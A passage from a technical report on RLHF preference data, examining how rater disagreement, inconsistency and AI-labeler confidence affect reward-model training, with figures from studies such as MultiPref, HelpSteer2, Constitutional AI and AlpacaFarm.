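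Whether inconsistent answers do harm also depends on the comparison. If nobody cares which of two greetings a chatbot uses, raters will choose roughly at random, and the reward model will correctly learn a gap near zero. Random answers do harm when they dilute the votes of people who do care, as the low-income students cared about the Pell Grant.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the labels substantially. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels toward leniency. But strict raters may look consistent however carefully they rate, because someone who scores almost everything near 100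 has little room to vary. If so, the filter removes lenient raters as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve reward models.

None of this can be checked on the data behind the first chat models. The researchers chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used feedback datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. Some unknown part of the disagreement in the older pipelines therefore came from raters being inconsistent in their own judgments, and a developer who kept every vote would have kept that inconsistency too.

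### What reward models do with split votes

Zhang and colleagues also used the repeated labels to compare two ways of training a reward model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, as a Bradley-Terry reward model. One version trained on a single label per comparison, the majority's choice, and the other treated every rater's vote as a separate training example. They then measured how strongly each version favored the answer it scored higher on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset, where a value of 0.5 would mean no preference.

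The second version is the better stand-in for pipelines that collected one label per comparison, because it also trains on individual votes.

On MultiPref comparisons where raters agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred. Training on all the votes lowered that average to 67%. On comparisons that most raters had called a tie, it lowered the average from 66% to 58%. In both cases, the score gap between responses about halved, though this conversion is rough because the chances are averages. Cheng and colleagues' square-root rule predicts a very similar reduction for four raters. On HelpSteer2 comparisons where raters agreed, the drop was much smaller, from 75% to 72%.

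So training on individual votes lowered the model's confidence on all comparisons. This is partly desirable, since it brings overall confidence closer to the rate at which people agree. But confidence fell no more on the comparisons that had divided people than on the others. The researchers report that the gaps on diverging comparisons were similar to those on comparisons with high agreement, whichever labels they trained on.

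The pattern was slightly milder in a second type of reward model, which learned to predict the raters' combined 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. Its average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed, 0.86 where they called a tie, and 1.22 on diverging comparisons, halfway between the two. But the model was more decisive where raters felt strongly on both sides, with a gap of 1.34.

They also tested this directly by treating a small score gap as a sign that raters would split. They scored this method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a comparison on which raters had significant preferences in opposite directions as more likely to be divided than one on which raters agreed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

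| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, with ties and strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Chance of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

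Both Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance on both datasets. Two much larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref, scoring 0.494 and 0.400.

This result is compatible with the mathematics of the Bradley-Terry model. Trained on all the votes, the model should learn a small gap wherever people split, but the theory describes the best scores for answers that raters have labeled many times, and these comparisons were new. The reward model has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree, and with one score per answer, it can represent that only by scoring the two answers about the same. A network that has learned the average taste may score a long, carefully formatted answer well above a short, plain one, even if a third of people prefer the short one.

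The definitions may push the result slightly below chance. A comparison counts as significantly diverging only if raters on both sides had strong preferences, so the two answers were probably quite different. The high-agreement group includes comparisons where every rater mildly preferred the same answer, and small reward gaps would be correct for those.

#### Models that can represent a spread

The last three rows of the table show models that can represent a spread of opinion. The first, Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-spread model, was trained only on which answer each rater chose. On these votes, it was better than chance at finding comparisons that divided raters but barely better than chance at predicting which answer people preferred.

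Zhang and colleagues also had the model predict an average and a spread for each answer, but they trained it differently. They assume that each rater perceives some difference between the two answers, drawn from the bell curve that the model predicts. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. They train the model to match the share of raters who gave each label. The model also allows a rater's opinions of the two answers to be correlated, since someone who likes one answer will often like a similar one. They identify a comparison as divided when the spread is wide and the averages are close.

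This version predicted people's choices as well as the Bradley-Terry models and reached 0.615 on MultiPref. The best result, 0.648, came from a model that predicts the chance of each score from 1 to 5 and flags answers likely to get both a 1 and a 5. These improvements are modest. Given one comparison that divided raters and one on which they agreed, the best model still misidentifies the divided one more than a third of the time.

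This last model seems to do better at the extremes. The researchers ran it on answers to prompts from WildBench, a set of real user requests for testing chatbots, and read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. Some chatbots complied and others refused on 21 of them, and another eight were unclear requests.

More of this may have been possible with the labels early developers collected than you might expect. Matching the share of raters who gave each label is mathematically the same as fitting every label separately, as with hard and soft labels. The method therefore hardly needs to know which votes belong to the same comparison, though it does use the share of ties on each comparison to set how closely opinions of the two answers move together. It needs a record of ties and strengths, which Stiennon and colleagues' nine-point ratings provided.

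That argument is based on the form of the loss. The experiment doesn't test it, because its models were trained on three to five votes for every comparison. With only one vote for each, the same method would have had to learn the pattern from much noisier data.

### Divided comparisons as training data

If divided comparisons are hard to recognize, a developer might think of leaving them out. The summary data from OpenAI allow a test, because some of its comparisons had many labels. One pair of summaries got 11 votes each, and another got 22 votes to none. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the comparisons that more than one person had labeled and built four training sets of 2,000:

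- the comparisons with the highest agreement
- those with the lowest agreement
- a set with the same range of agreement as the original data
- a random sample

They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons. The model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate and improved fastest during training. The model trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst, and the other two were much closer to the best than to the worst.

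It makes sense that the divided comparisons did badly alone, because when raters split 11 to 11, the summary listed as the winner was picked by chance. But the set with the highest agreement didn't do best either. Gooding and Mansoor think this is because agreement depends mostly on how much the two summaries differ in quality. If one has an obvious fault, everyone agrees, and the reward model learns to spot obvious faults. Closer comparisons teach it about differences that are harder to judge.

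They checked this against expert ratings of news summaries. The model trained on high agreement matched the experts best on whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, with a rank correlation of 0.75, against 0.35 for the model trained on the full range. The full-range model matched them better on whether a summary had picked out the relevant content, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.51. The model trained on the lowest agreement reached only 0.09 on relevance. This may be why Stiennon and colleagues' reward model got worse without the labels that raters were unsure about.

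The evidence for a difference between the full-range set and the random sample is weaker. A random sample also has roughly the original range of agreement, so the two sets should have been similar, and chance could explain the gap between two training runs. This is encouraging for single-label pipelines, because a developer who picks comparisons at random and labels each once will include the divided ones in their natural proportion without knowing which they are. But the experiment used the votes only to decide which comparisons went into which set, so it doesn't show what a model could learn from data on how the raters split.

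### The votes as a measure of strength

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried this on MultiPref in *ResponseRank*. They point out that a reward model can't easily learn how strong a preference is when each comparison appears only once in its training data, as is typical in large-scale RLHF. So they rank comparisons by preference strength using a second source of information, such as agreement between raters.

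Suppose all four raters agreed on one comparison and three of four agreed on another. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the winning answers treats the two alike. If the reward model has a gap of 2 on one and 1 on the other, the loss is the same whichever way round they are. ResponseRank treats the two comparisons as entries in a ranking, strongest first, with a fixed zero at the end. The chance it gives to that ranking is

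e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1) × e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)

where d₁ is the gap on the unanimous comparison and d₂ the gap on the other. With gaps of 2 and 1 the chance is 49%, and with 1 and 2 it is 22%. Training therefore pushes the model to make the larger gap the one on which people agreed. The size of the split doesn't matter, only the order. If a group contains just one comparison, the formula turns back into the Bradley-Terry model.

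The experiment used 30 random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Using agreement between raters raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of comparisons from outside the training data, by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It also matched the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer comparisons.

This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that vote splits contain useful information that the winning answers leave out. But the saving is in the number of comparisons, and measuring agreement takes four votes on each. If the ordinary model could have managed with one label per comparison, the new method would need 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 times as many labels to match it. Stiennon and colleagues' decision to collect more comparisons instead of more votes on each one still looks defensible.

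Second, even when Kaufmann and colleagues put the comparisons in random order, the ranking method did a little better than the ordinary model on held-out MultiPref comparisons. This suggests that the ranking loss also stops the model from memorizing its training data. The random order gave no benefit on RewardBench 2, so the real ranking's gain there seems to come from the raters' agreement.

They also tried two signals that a single rater can supply. The first was how long the rater took, on the theory that people decide faster when they feel strongly. It performed poorly, perhaps because MultiPref's raters had several other questions to answer about each comparison. The second was whether the rater called an answer slightly or clearly better, which gave a gain of 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. In this method, the signals that a one-label pipeline could easily have collected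 helped much less than other raters' judgments of the same pair.

### Estimating the split with a language model

Developers who already have a large dataset with one label per comparison can't go back and ask four people. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, say that doing so would be prohibitively expensive and suggest asking a language model instead. They had Llama-3 70B choose between the two answers ten times for every comparison, with some randomness in its output to imitate a group of people. The more one-sided the ten choices, the higher a number called the margin:

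m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A 10–0 split gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. The human label still determines which answer wins, but the loss now also trains the model to score the winner higher by that margin.

The method widens the reward gap on clear comparisons and leaves it alone on divided ones. For the usual population, in which 80% prefer A, the best gap is about 1.81 if the language model's ten choices also split eight to two, compared with 1.39 under the ordinary loss. The method therefore overstates the true preference rate here, even though the language model's choices match it, but it can separate clear cases from divided ones.

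This study is directly relevant to the older pipelines because its training data included Anthropic's comparisons and OpenAI's summary comparisons. To test the reward models, the researchers took 25 comparisons from each of six datasets, two of which weren't used in training. Three people guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers averaged the guesses. They report that this method is more reliable than asking the three people which answer they prefer.

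The ordinary reward model, trained without margins, followed those guesses to some extent. On the four datasets it had trained on, its predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the estimated splits. Across all six datasets, the correlation was 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several good answers. With margins, the correlation on prompts with several good answers rose to 0.63, and the other didn't change. The largest gain was on PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, while the correlation fell slightly on two of the other datasets. With 25 comparisons per dataset, the changes on individual datasets could easily be chance.

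The ordinary model's correlation of 0.73 is some evidence that training on single labels from many people gives a model's scores some information about the preference rate. The evidence would be stronger if the splits had come from real votes instead of three people's guesses about what others would choose. Those guesses may lean toward common sense about quality, which a reward model learns best anyway, and the model had trained on these same four datasets. The correlation is also compatible with the AUROC results on MultiPref, because a reward model can score a clearly better answer far above a bad one, and so follow the general pattern, but still fail to predict which pairs of decent answers will divide people.

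The margins depend on a language model's ten choices resembling those of ten people. Padmakumar and colleagues say the evidence for this is mixed, and they warn that synthetic judgments could misrepresent some groups of users in ways that are hard to detect.

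## How much spread AI labelers produce

Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model choose between two answers ten times and treated the results as ten votes. Developers who use AI feedback more often ask once and keep the probability that the model gives each option. Either way, the label can fall between 0 and 1, so it can express a kind of spread that a single either-or choice from one rater can't. That spread has several possible sources, most of which have little to do with how many people would prefer each answer.

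### From a question to a soft label

For *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and drew one at random for every comparison. Under one principle, the labeler had to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The labeler's prompt also contained a few worked examples and marked the two answers (A) and (B). The researchers took the model's probabilities of continuing with "(A)" and "(B)" and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the model gave A 0.42 and B 0.18, with the rest on other words, the soft label for A would be 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7.

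A reward model that fits a label of 0.7 learns a reward gap of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The researchers got much worse results with hard labels.

Drawing principles at random works a little like assigning raters at random. Each comparison got one principle, which the reward model never received. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' terms, the principle is hidden context, and the reward model learns an average over the list. Bai and colleagues found that random drawing made the reward model's scores noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout. But many of the 16 principles were nearly the same, and the researchers say they picked them ad hoc, so their variety is limited to what a few people at one company thought to write down.

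The researchers also had the labeler reason in writing before it answered. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better answer, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. A chat model tuned on those labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers clamped the labels. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and the researchers settled on 40% to 60%, which helped more.

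Most labels started near 0 or 1, so clamping moved most of them to exactly 0.4 or 0.6. A reward model that fits these labels learns a gap of at most ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 between the scores of two responses. Raters who split 60 to 40 on every comparison would produce the same gap, and two such raters would agree only 52% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time. On paper, then, these AI labels had far more spread than the human ones, but the spread was the same for a request to build a bomb as for a borderline joke. The researchers chose the amount of spread because the trained model behaved better with it.

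Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used a similar method with PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model. They asked for a preferred response, "1" or "2", and turned the probabilities of those two tokens into a soft label. The order of the answers can affect a model's preference, especially if the model is small, so they asked twice with the answers swapped and averaged the results. If a labeler gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. A labeler that gives 0.6 both times produces the same label, although the first labeler is mostly responding to position.

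Their labeler also wrote out its reasoning first. One way to restore spread after that is to sample several pieces of reasoning and average the resulting labels, which Bai and colleagues had mentioned but not done. When Lee and colleagues tried it, agreement with human labels fell. But their measure rounds every soft label to a plain choice before comparing it with one human choice, so it can't show whether 0.6 described a close comparison better than 0.95.

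*RLAIF vs. RLHF: Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with AI Feedback* reports that the best prompt matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time, and compares this with the 73% to 77% agreement between people in OpenAI's summary project. The comparison favors the AI labeler, because the 78% was measured only on summary pairs where the human rater was highly confident.

### Confidence and shares of people

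A label of 0.7 from a model measures how strongly that model favors A, given its prompt. Bai and colleagues trusted such labels because they were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers the labeler gave about 70% were right about 70% of the time. They checked this on test questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each with one designated better answer. The check could therefore measure how often the labeler was right, but not whether its labels predicted a split among raters.

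Even checking an AI labeler against real raters wouldn't show whether its probabilities reflect disagreement between raters if each comparison had only one human label. Take 100 comparisons on which the labeler gives A 0.7. In one case, everybody prefers A on 70 of them and B on the other 30, and the labeler can't tell which are which. In another, raters split 70 to 30 on every comparison. One random rater per comparison would choose A about 70 times in both cases, so the labeler would look equally well calibrated. Two raters per comparison would distinguish the cases, since they would always agree in the first and agree 58% of the time in the second.

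A labeler's confidence should match the preference rate if it has learned to predict individual people's choices. The loss from the first section is lowest at the preference rate, so training on many people's separate choices moves a model toward that rate for every kind of comparison it can recognize. A labeler trained only on a large amount of text may have learned some of the same things from people arguing about similar questions, but its training doesn't require its probability for "(A)" to equal the share of people who would choose (A).

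There is a little evidence that an AI judge's choices are related to how strongly people agree. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a language-model judge compared 50 pairs of arguments for persuasiveness. The more people preferred an argument, the more likely the judge was to pick it (correlation 0.49). The judge also matched the majority somewhat more often on pairs where people agreed more strongly. The judge only picked one argument from each pair, so these results don't show what probabilities it would assign.

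The judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed only 56% of the time. The paper treats this as a clear win for the judge, but the first figure measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. If people had split in the same ratio on every pair, 56% agreement would mean a split of about 67 to 33, and a single person would match the majority about 67% of the time. With 50 pairs, the judge's five-point lead over a single person is well within chance.

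### Simulated raters with added noise

Spread mattered in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) because its language models were meant to replace crowdworkers so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. The replacement would be useful only if training on the models' labels behaved like training on human labels.

The first AI labeler was a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0, which makes the model give its most likely answer every time. It agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did, so it was good enough if agreement was the only criterion.

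Training, however, gave a different result. As a developer tunes a chat model harder against a reward model, its answers usually improve at first and then get worse, because tuning starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This over-optimization occurred with the crowdworkers' labels but not with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, so a researcher relying on that simulator would have concluded that it was safe to tune for much longer.

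Dubois and colleagues added spread in two ways. First, they built a pool of 13 simulated raters, five using GPT-4, four using ChatGPT and four using an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The raters had different prompts, worked examples and output formats, and they answered with some randomness. One GPT-4 rater had instructions to prefer long answers, and another to prefer short ones. Then they flipped 25% of the labels at random.

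Spread here is how often a single label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The last column below shows how often people preferred the tuned model's answers to Davinci003's. Before tuning, they preferred the model's answers 44% of the time.

| Source of labels | Label differs from majority | Over-optimization | Win rate after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prompt | 10% | No | 50% |
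| 13 simulated raters | 26% | No | – |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% of labels flipped | 43% | Yes | 43% |
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes | 55% |

Most of the effect came from the flipped labels. The 13 raters without flips didn't produce over-optimization, while one GPT-4 prompt with flips seemed to. The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and settled on 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimization. They chose the rate to reproduce that effect and didn't estimate it from how often people contradict themselves.

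The experiment doesn't establish that disagreement between people acts as random noise in training. Without coin flips, the pool had less spread than the crowdworkers, so the flips may have helped by increasing the amount of spread, whatever its kind. A more varied pool might have worked without them.

The final column also counts against the idea. The crowdworkers' labels had more than three times the spread of GPT-4's, yet they produced the best model, while the noisy simulator produced one no better than the starting point. Human variation may contain something useful that random noise lacks. A more mundane explanation is that crowdworkers also judged the finished models, which gave the model trained on their preferences an advantage.

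Random flips push the labels toward an even split by a fixed rule, so they add no information about which comparisons are contested. With 25% of labels flipped, a comparison where everyone would have chosen A gets 75% of its labels for A, an 80/20 split becomes 65/35, and an even split stays even.

Two details of the method show how spread can disappear unintentionally. ChatGPT sometimes replied that neither answer was better and that it depended on personal preferences. That may well have been the most accurate label, but the software couldn't use it, so the researchers made the words "Neither" and "Both" less likely. They also compared every crowdworker with GPT-4 and removed one who agreed with it only about half the time. This is a reasonable way to catch someone clicking at random, but it also means that an AI labeler helped decide whose labels counted as human feedback.

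### Different models on the same comparisons

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the 2025 study people are most likely to cite to show that AI labelers agree too much. Three PhD students and six language models labeled a sample of 300 prompts with two answers each. The students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time. The paper says that agreement between the models "consistently surpasses 90%", but its table shows two of the 15 pairs of models at 89.6%. The other 13 are above 90%, with the highest at 96%.

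Average agreement over the 15 pairs is about 92.7%. Ignoring ties, the conversion from the first section gives a split of roughly 96 to 4, compared with 88 to 12 for the students. The dissenting share among the models was therefore about a third of that among the students.

Several features of the study raise the models' agreement. The prompts came from Chinese university subjects, where many questions have a correct answer. The candidate answers came from 65 models of very different sizes, and Jin and colleagues picked dissimilar answers, so one was often plainly better. They also averaged each model's scores over both orders of the answers, which removes some instability. The students judged each pair once and could call a tie, which probably lowered their agreement a little. The six judging models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, date from 2023 and 2024.

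Agreement is lower than the 90% in newer measurements. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 language-model judges on 50,013 pairs of answers, and on average two judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time. That is close to the 72% to 73% that OpenAI reported for its human raters in 2020 and 2022. The pairs come from many sources, including LMArena, where the public votes between chatbots' answers. The answers in a pair are probably much closer in quality than those in *TaP*.

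*JudgeProfile* also singles out 11,524 pairs as subjective. Agreement on these was 49.8%, compared with 81.1% on the rest. The first figure is close to the minimum, because even if 21 judges split 11 to 10 on every pair, 47.6% of the possible pairings of judges would agree. (The minimum would be lower if judges could also call ties.) The subjective pairs must therefore have divided the panel almost evenly, which suggests that the researchers chose them for that reason. They don't show how often judges would disagree on questions of taste in general.

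The judges apparently agreed far more about what the answers were like than about which was better. Even on the subjective pairs, they agreed 84.3% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. This suggests they differed mostly in how much weight they gave each attribute. Ziegler and colleagues explained disagreement between careful human raters the same way in 2019.

Panels of models might substitute for panels of people, but the models' judgments aren't independent. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared answers that contained advertisements. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K3 agreed more with one another than with Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A majority vote of all eight predicted people's preferences less well than one small model trained on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues had noticed similar clusters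 in 2023, when changing the underlying model produced more variety than changing the prompt did.

The five judges in the first cluster may provide only two or three independent votes. The split among them also depends on which companies' models the developer includes. Two recent methods are meant to address this. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares the variety in a panel of 32 models with the distribution of human labels on the same items, without assuming that each item has one true label. *BayesJudge* (2026) models human and AI votes separately. It gives each human rater a personal pattern of errors, each language model a bias toward answers in one position, and each comparison its own amount of ambiguity. This is meant to avoid counting a model's preference for whichever answer comes first as disagreement about the answers.

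A panel's spread affects training only if the developer uses the panel's labels. Jin and colleagues had several models annotate their comparisons, but they built the final dataset from GPT-4's annotations alone and left combining the other models' annotations for later. Ziegler and colleagues had done much the same with their five raters' votes.

### The same model asked again

Repeated runs of one model usually give very little spread. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a pilot test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. All ten verdicts matched on 40 of the 50 pairs. Two runs disagreed 6.4% of the time on average across all pairs, and about a third of the time on the ten unstable pairs.

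If a developer treated these ten runs as ten voters, 80% of the comparisons would look unanimous. In MultiPref, human raters diverged on 39% of comparisons. The two sets of questions are different, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports more instability, with an average flip rate of 13.6% across 29 tasks and a rate above 20% on 28% of the questions. Its judges also often picked a winner between two answers even when their average scores for the two were nearly the same, so a forced choice can hide how close a judge's assessment was.

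The broadest comparison is in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), whose researchers tested judges on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and JudgeBench. They measured how consistent each judge was across repeated runs, using Krippendorff's alpha, and how often its verdict changed when they swapped the order of the answers. These are seven of their judges:

| Judge | Alpha, MT-Bench | Changed by order, MT-Bench | Alpha, JudgeBench | Changed by order, JudgeBench |
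|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| GLM-5 | 0.934 | 9.6% | 0.840 | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 0.892 | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |

Kreutzer and colleagues' translation students averaged an alpha of 0.51 when they judged the same pairs twice, so all of these models are far more consistent with themselves than the students were. Current models also seem to have the low variance that Dubois and colleagues saw in GPT-4 in 2023.

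Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable judge in the table, yet on JudgeBench it changed its verdict on more than a third of the pairs when the answers swapped places. Its runs agree partly because the same order leads it to the same mistake. If a developer averaged over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, many of those pairs would get labels near 0.5, and a reader might mistake them for evenly divided questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6, this spread nearly disappears. Better labelers therefore tend to produce less spread from order, which is good for accuracy but leaves fewer labels near 0.5.

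In contrast, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 over three runs on MT-Bench. Progress between models is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.265 and the 0.954 of Llama 3.3 70B on the same benchmark. The two studies may have used different amounts of randomness, or one may have had the model give scores while the other had it pick a winner. A developer can get more varied labels from the same model by changing settings like these, so alpha depends on the setup as well as the model.

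### Comparisons that divide people

An AI labeler's spread can stand in for human disagreement only if it appears on the comparisons where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by using a standard judging prompt that allows ties and counting how often the judge named a winner.

| Type of comparison | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
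| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the AI judge was just as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. It called more ties where most people had called a tie, so it could recognize answers of similar quality, but it couldn't recognize when two very different answers appealed to different people. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive when raters disagreed, except where they felt strongly on both sides. The reward models trained on these datasets followed much the same pattern.

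Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call a tie whenever people are likely to disagree. That is debatable, since a 60/40 split isn't a tie. But by any standard, a judge is a poor source of information about human disagreement if it is just as decisive when people disagree as when they agree.

The judge also tended to favor the same kinds of answers. On diverging comparisons where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both answers refused, it favored ones that suggested professional help, while flat statements that the chatbot couldn't comply lost 71% of the time. For unclear prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user what they meant.

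This affects the preference rate as well as the vote split. If half of all people would want a clarifying question, a judge consistently biased against such questions would still choose one far less than half the time, no matter how many comparisons it labeled.

The judge results are from 2025. They are consistent with the 2026 finding that judges pick winners between answers they score almost equally, though that finding compares verdicts with the judge's own scores, not with human votes. The stability of current models gives no reason to expect improvement, because a judge that returns the same verdict ten times out of ten is no more likely to show where people disagree.

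### Confidence as a weight

Some developers use a labeler's uncertainty to decide which comparisons matter. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a very small language model on a portion of the human labels, usually 30%, with the Bradley-Terry loss. The small model then labeled the remaining comparisons, and a larger model learned from those labels through DPO. Each comparison got the weight

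weight = 2 × (P − 0.5)

where P is the small model's probability for the answer it prefers. A probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 0.9, a probability of 0.6 gives 0.2, and a coin flip gives 0.

Afzali and colleagues report that this worked better than training on human labels for all the comparisons, even when only 20% of the data had human labels. In an earlier test, they kept only the 30% of comparisons on which the small model was most confident, and this also beat the human labels. That seems to conflict with Gooding and Mansoor, who found that the comparisons with the highest agreement between people didn't make the best training set. The difference may be that a small model's low-confidence labels are often wrong, so dropping them removes mistakes. The evaluation may also matter, because Afzali and colleagues used a pretrained reward model to judge whether the answers had improved,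 and an automated grader that gives each answer one score can't show whether a minority of people is worse off. They ran each experiment once.

Here a labeler's probability should come close to a preference rate, because the small model learned from individual people's choices. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on some type of comparison and the small model has learned this correctly. With 100 human labels, 60 pull toward A and 40 toward B, a net pull of 20. With 100 weighted labels, all of them pull toward A at a weight of 0.2, which is also a net pull of 20, so training starts out the same way in both cases.

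As the gap between the two scores grows, the 40 human labels for B counteract this more strongly, and the gap settles at ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. None of the weighted labels favor B, so the gap can keep growing until some other part of training stops it. A low weight slows this growth, but the labels no longer show that 40% of people preferred B.

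## What replacing raters with an AI labeler discards, measured against actual practice

An AI labeler can discard only the disagreement that human labels would have carried into training. The amount depends on the pipeline it replaces and on whether "disagreement" means a vote split, a preference rate or the identity of the people who disagreed. The pipelines behind chat assistants mostly used the preference rate, so the calculation starts with that.

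### How far the reward gap widens

InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time, which converts to a split of 84 to 16. Calculating a reward gap for a hundred similar comparisons that all divide raters in that proportion, such as encouraging comments against blunt ones on a hundred poems, requires three assumptions. Each label is a random draw from the rater population, the reward model pools the comparisons and fits their labels exactly, and the AI labeler leans the same way as most people. Real data break all of these assumptions to some degree. The calculation is original to this report, so it's only a guide to the size of the effect.

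| Who labels the 100 comparisons | Labels for the popular answer | Labels for the other answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater each | 84 | 16 | 1.66 |
| Majority of three raters | 93 | 7 | 2.61 |
| Majority of five raters | 97 | 3 | 3.42 |
| AI labeler that picks the popular answer 95% of the time | 95 | 5 | 2.94 |
| AI labeler that always picks the popular answer | 100 | 0 | No fixed limit |

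Compared with single human labels, the 95/5 labeler removes about two-thirds of the minority's labels. If a labeler always picks the same side, only regularization, such as penalizing large scores or stopping training early, limits the gap in scores.

A developer who merged five raters' votes into one label had already left the minority with fewer labels than the 95/5 AI labeler does. Soft labels can even overstate disagreement. *Constitutional AI* clamped its labels, which limited the gap between two responses' scores to about 0.41, far below what the human labels imply.

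The table compares a measured human figure with a made-up AI one. Jin and colleagues measured both on the same items. Their agreement rates, rounded to 80% for people and 90% for models, imply splits of 89/11 and 95/5, so pairwise disagreement is half as high for models as for people. With the more exact splits of 88/12 and 96/4, it is about two-thirds lower, and the gap grows from 1.97 to 3.23.

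Their data also help show whether the labelers favor the same answers as people. A student and a model agreed about 83% of the time on average, more often than two students did. If the models favored the same answer as the students on every comparison, only more consistently, the two splits would predict about 85%. The two-point shortfall would arise if the models favored the less popular answer on roughly 3% of comparisons. So on these prompts from university subjects, the models mostly exaggerated the students' preferences.

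Some of the 16 minority labels were slips, and losing those does no harm. Ghafouri and colleagues reported that PRISM's raters contradicted themselves 20% of the time by a broad count and about 6% by the strictest. If InstructGPT's raters did so 20% of the time, and their slips were independent, their settled preferences would split about 94 to 6, and a 95/5 labeler would discard almost nothing but noise. At 6%, the split would be 86 to 14, and the labeler would drop most of a real minority. The true rate could be anywhere between the two.

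#### What the chat model does with the gap

The size of the gap matters less than it seems when the chat model is choosing between only two answers. Lee and colleagues tuned their models with a weight of 0.95 on the reward and 0.05 on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model under those weights multiplies the odds of the higher-scored answer by e^(19 × gap), which is already about 2,200 for a 60/40 split. Real tuning stops well short of that optimum but pushes in the same direction, and the blunt comments nearly disappear whether the reward model learned a gap of 1.66 or 2.94.

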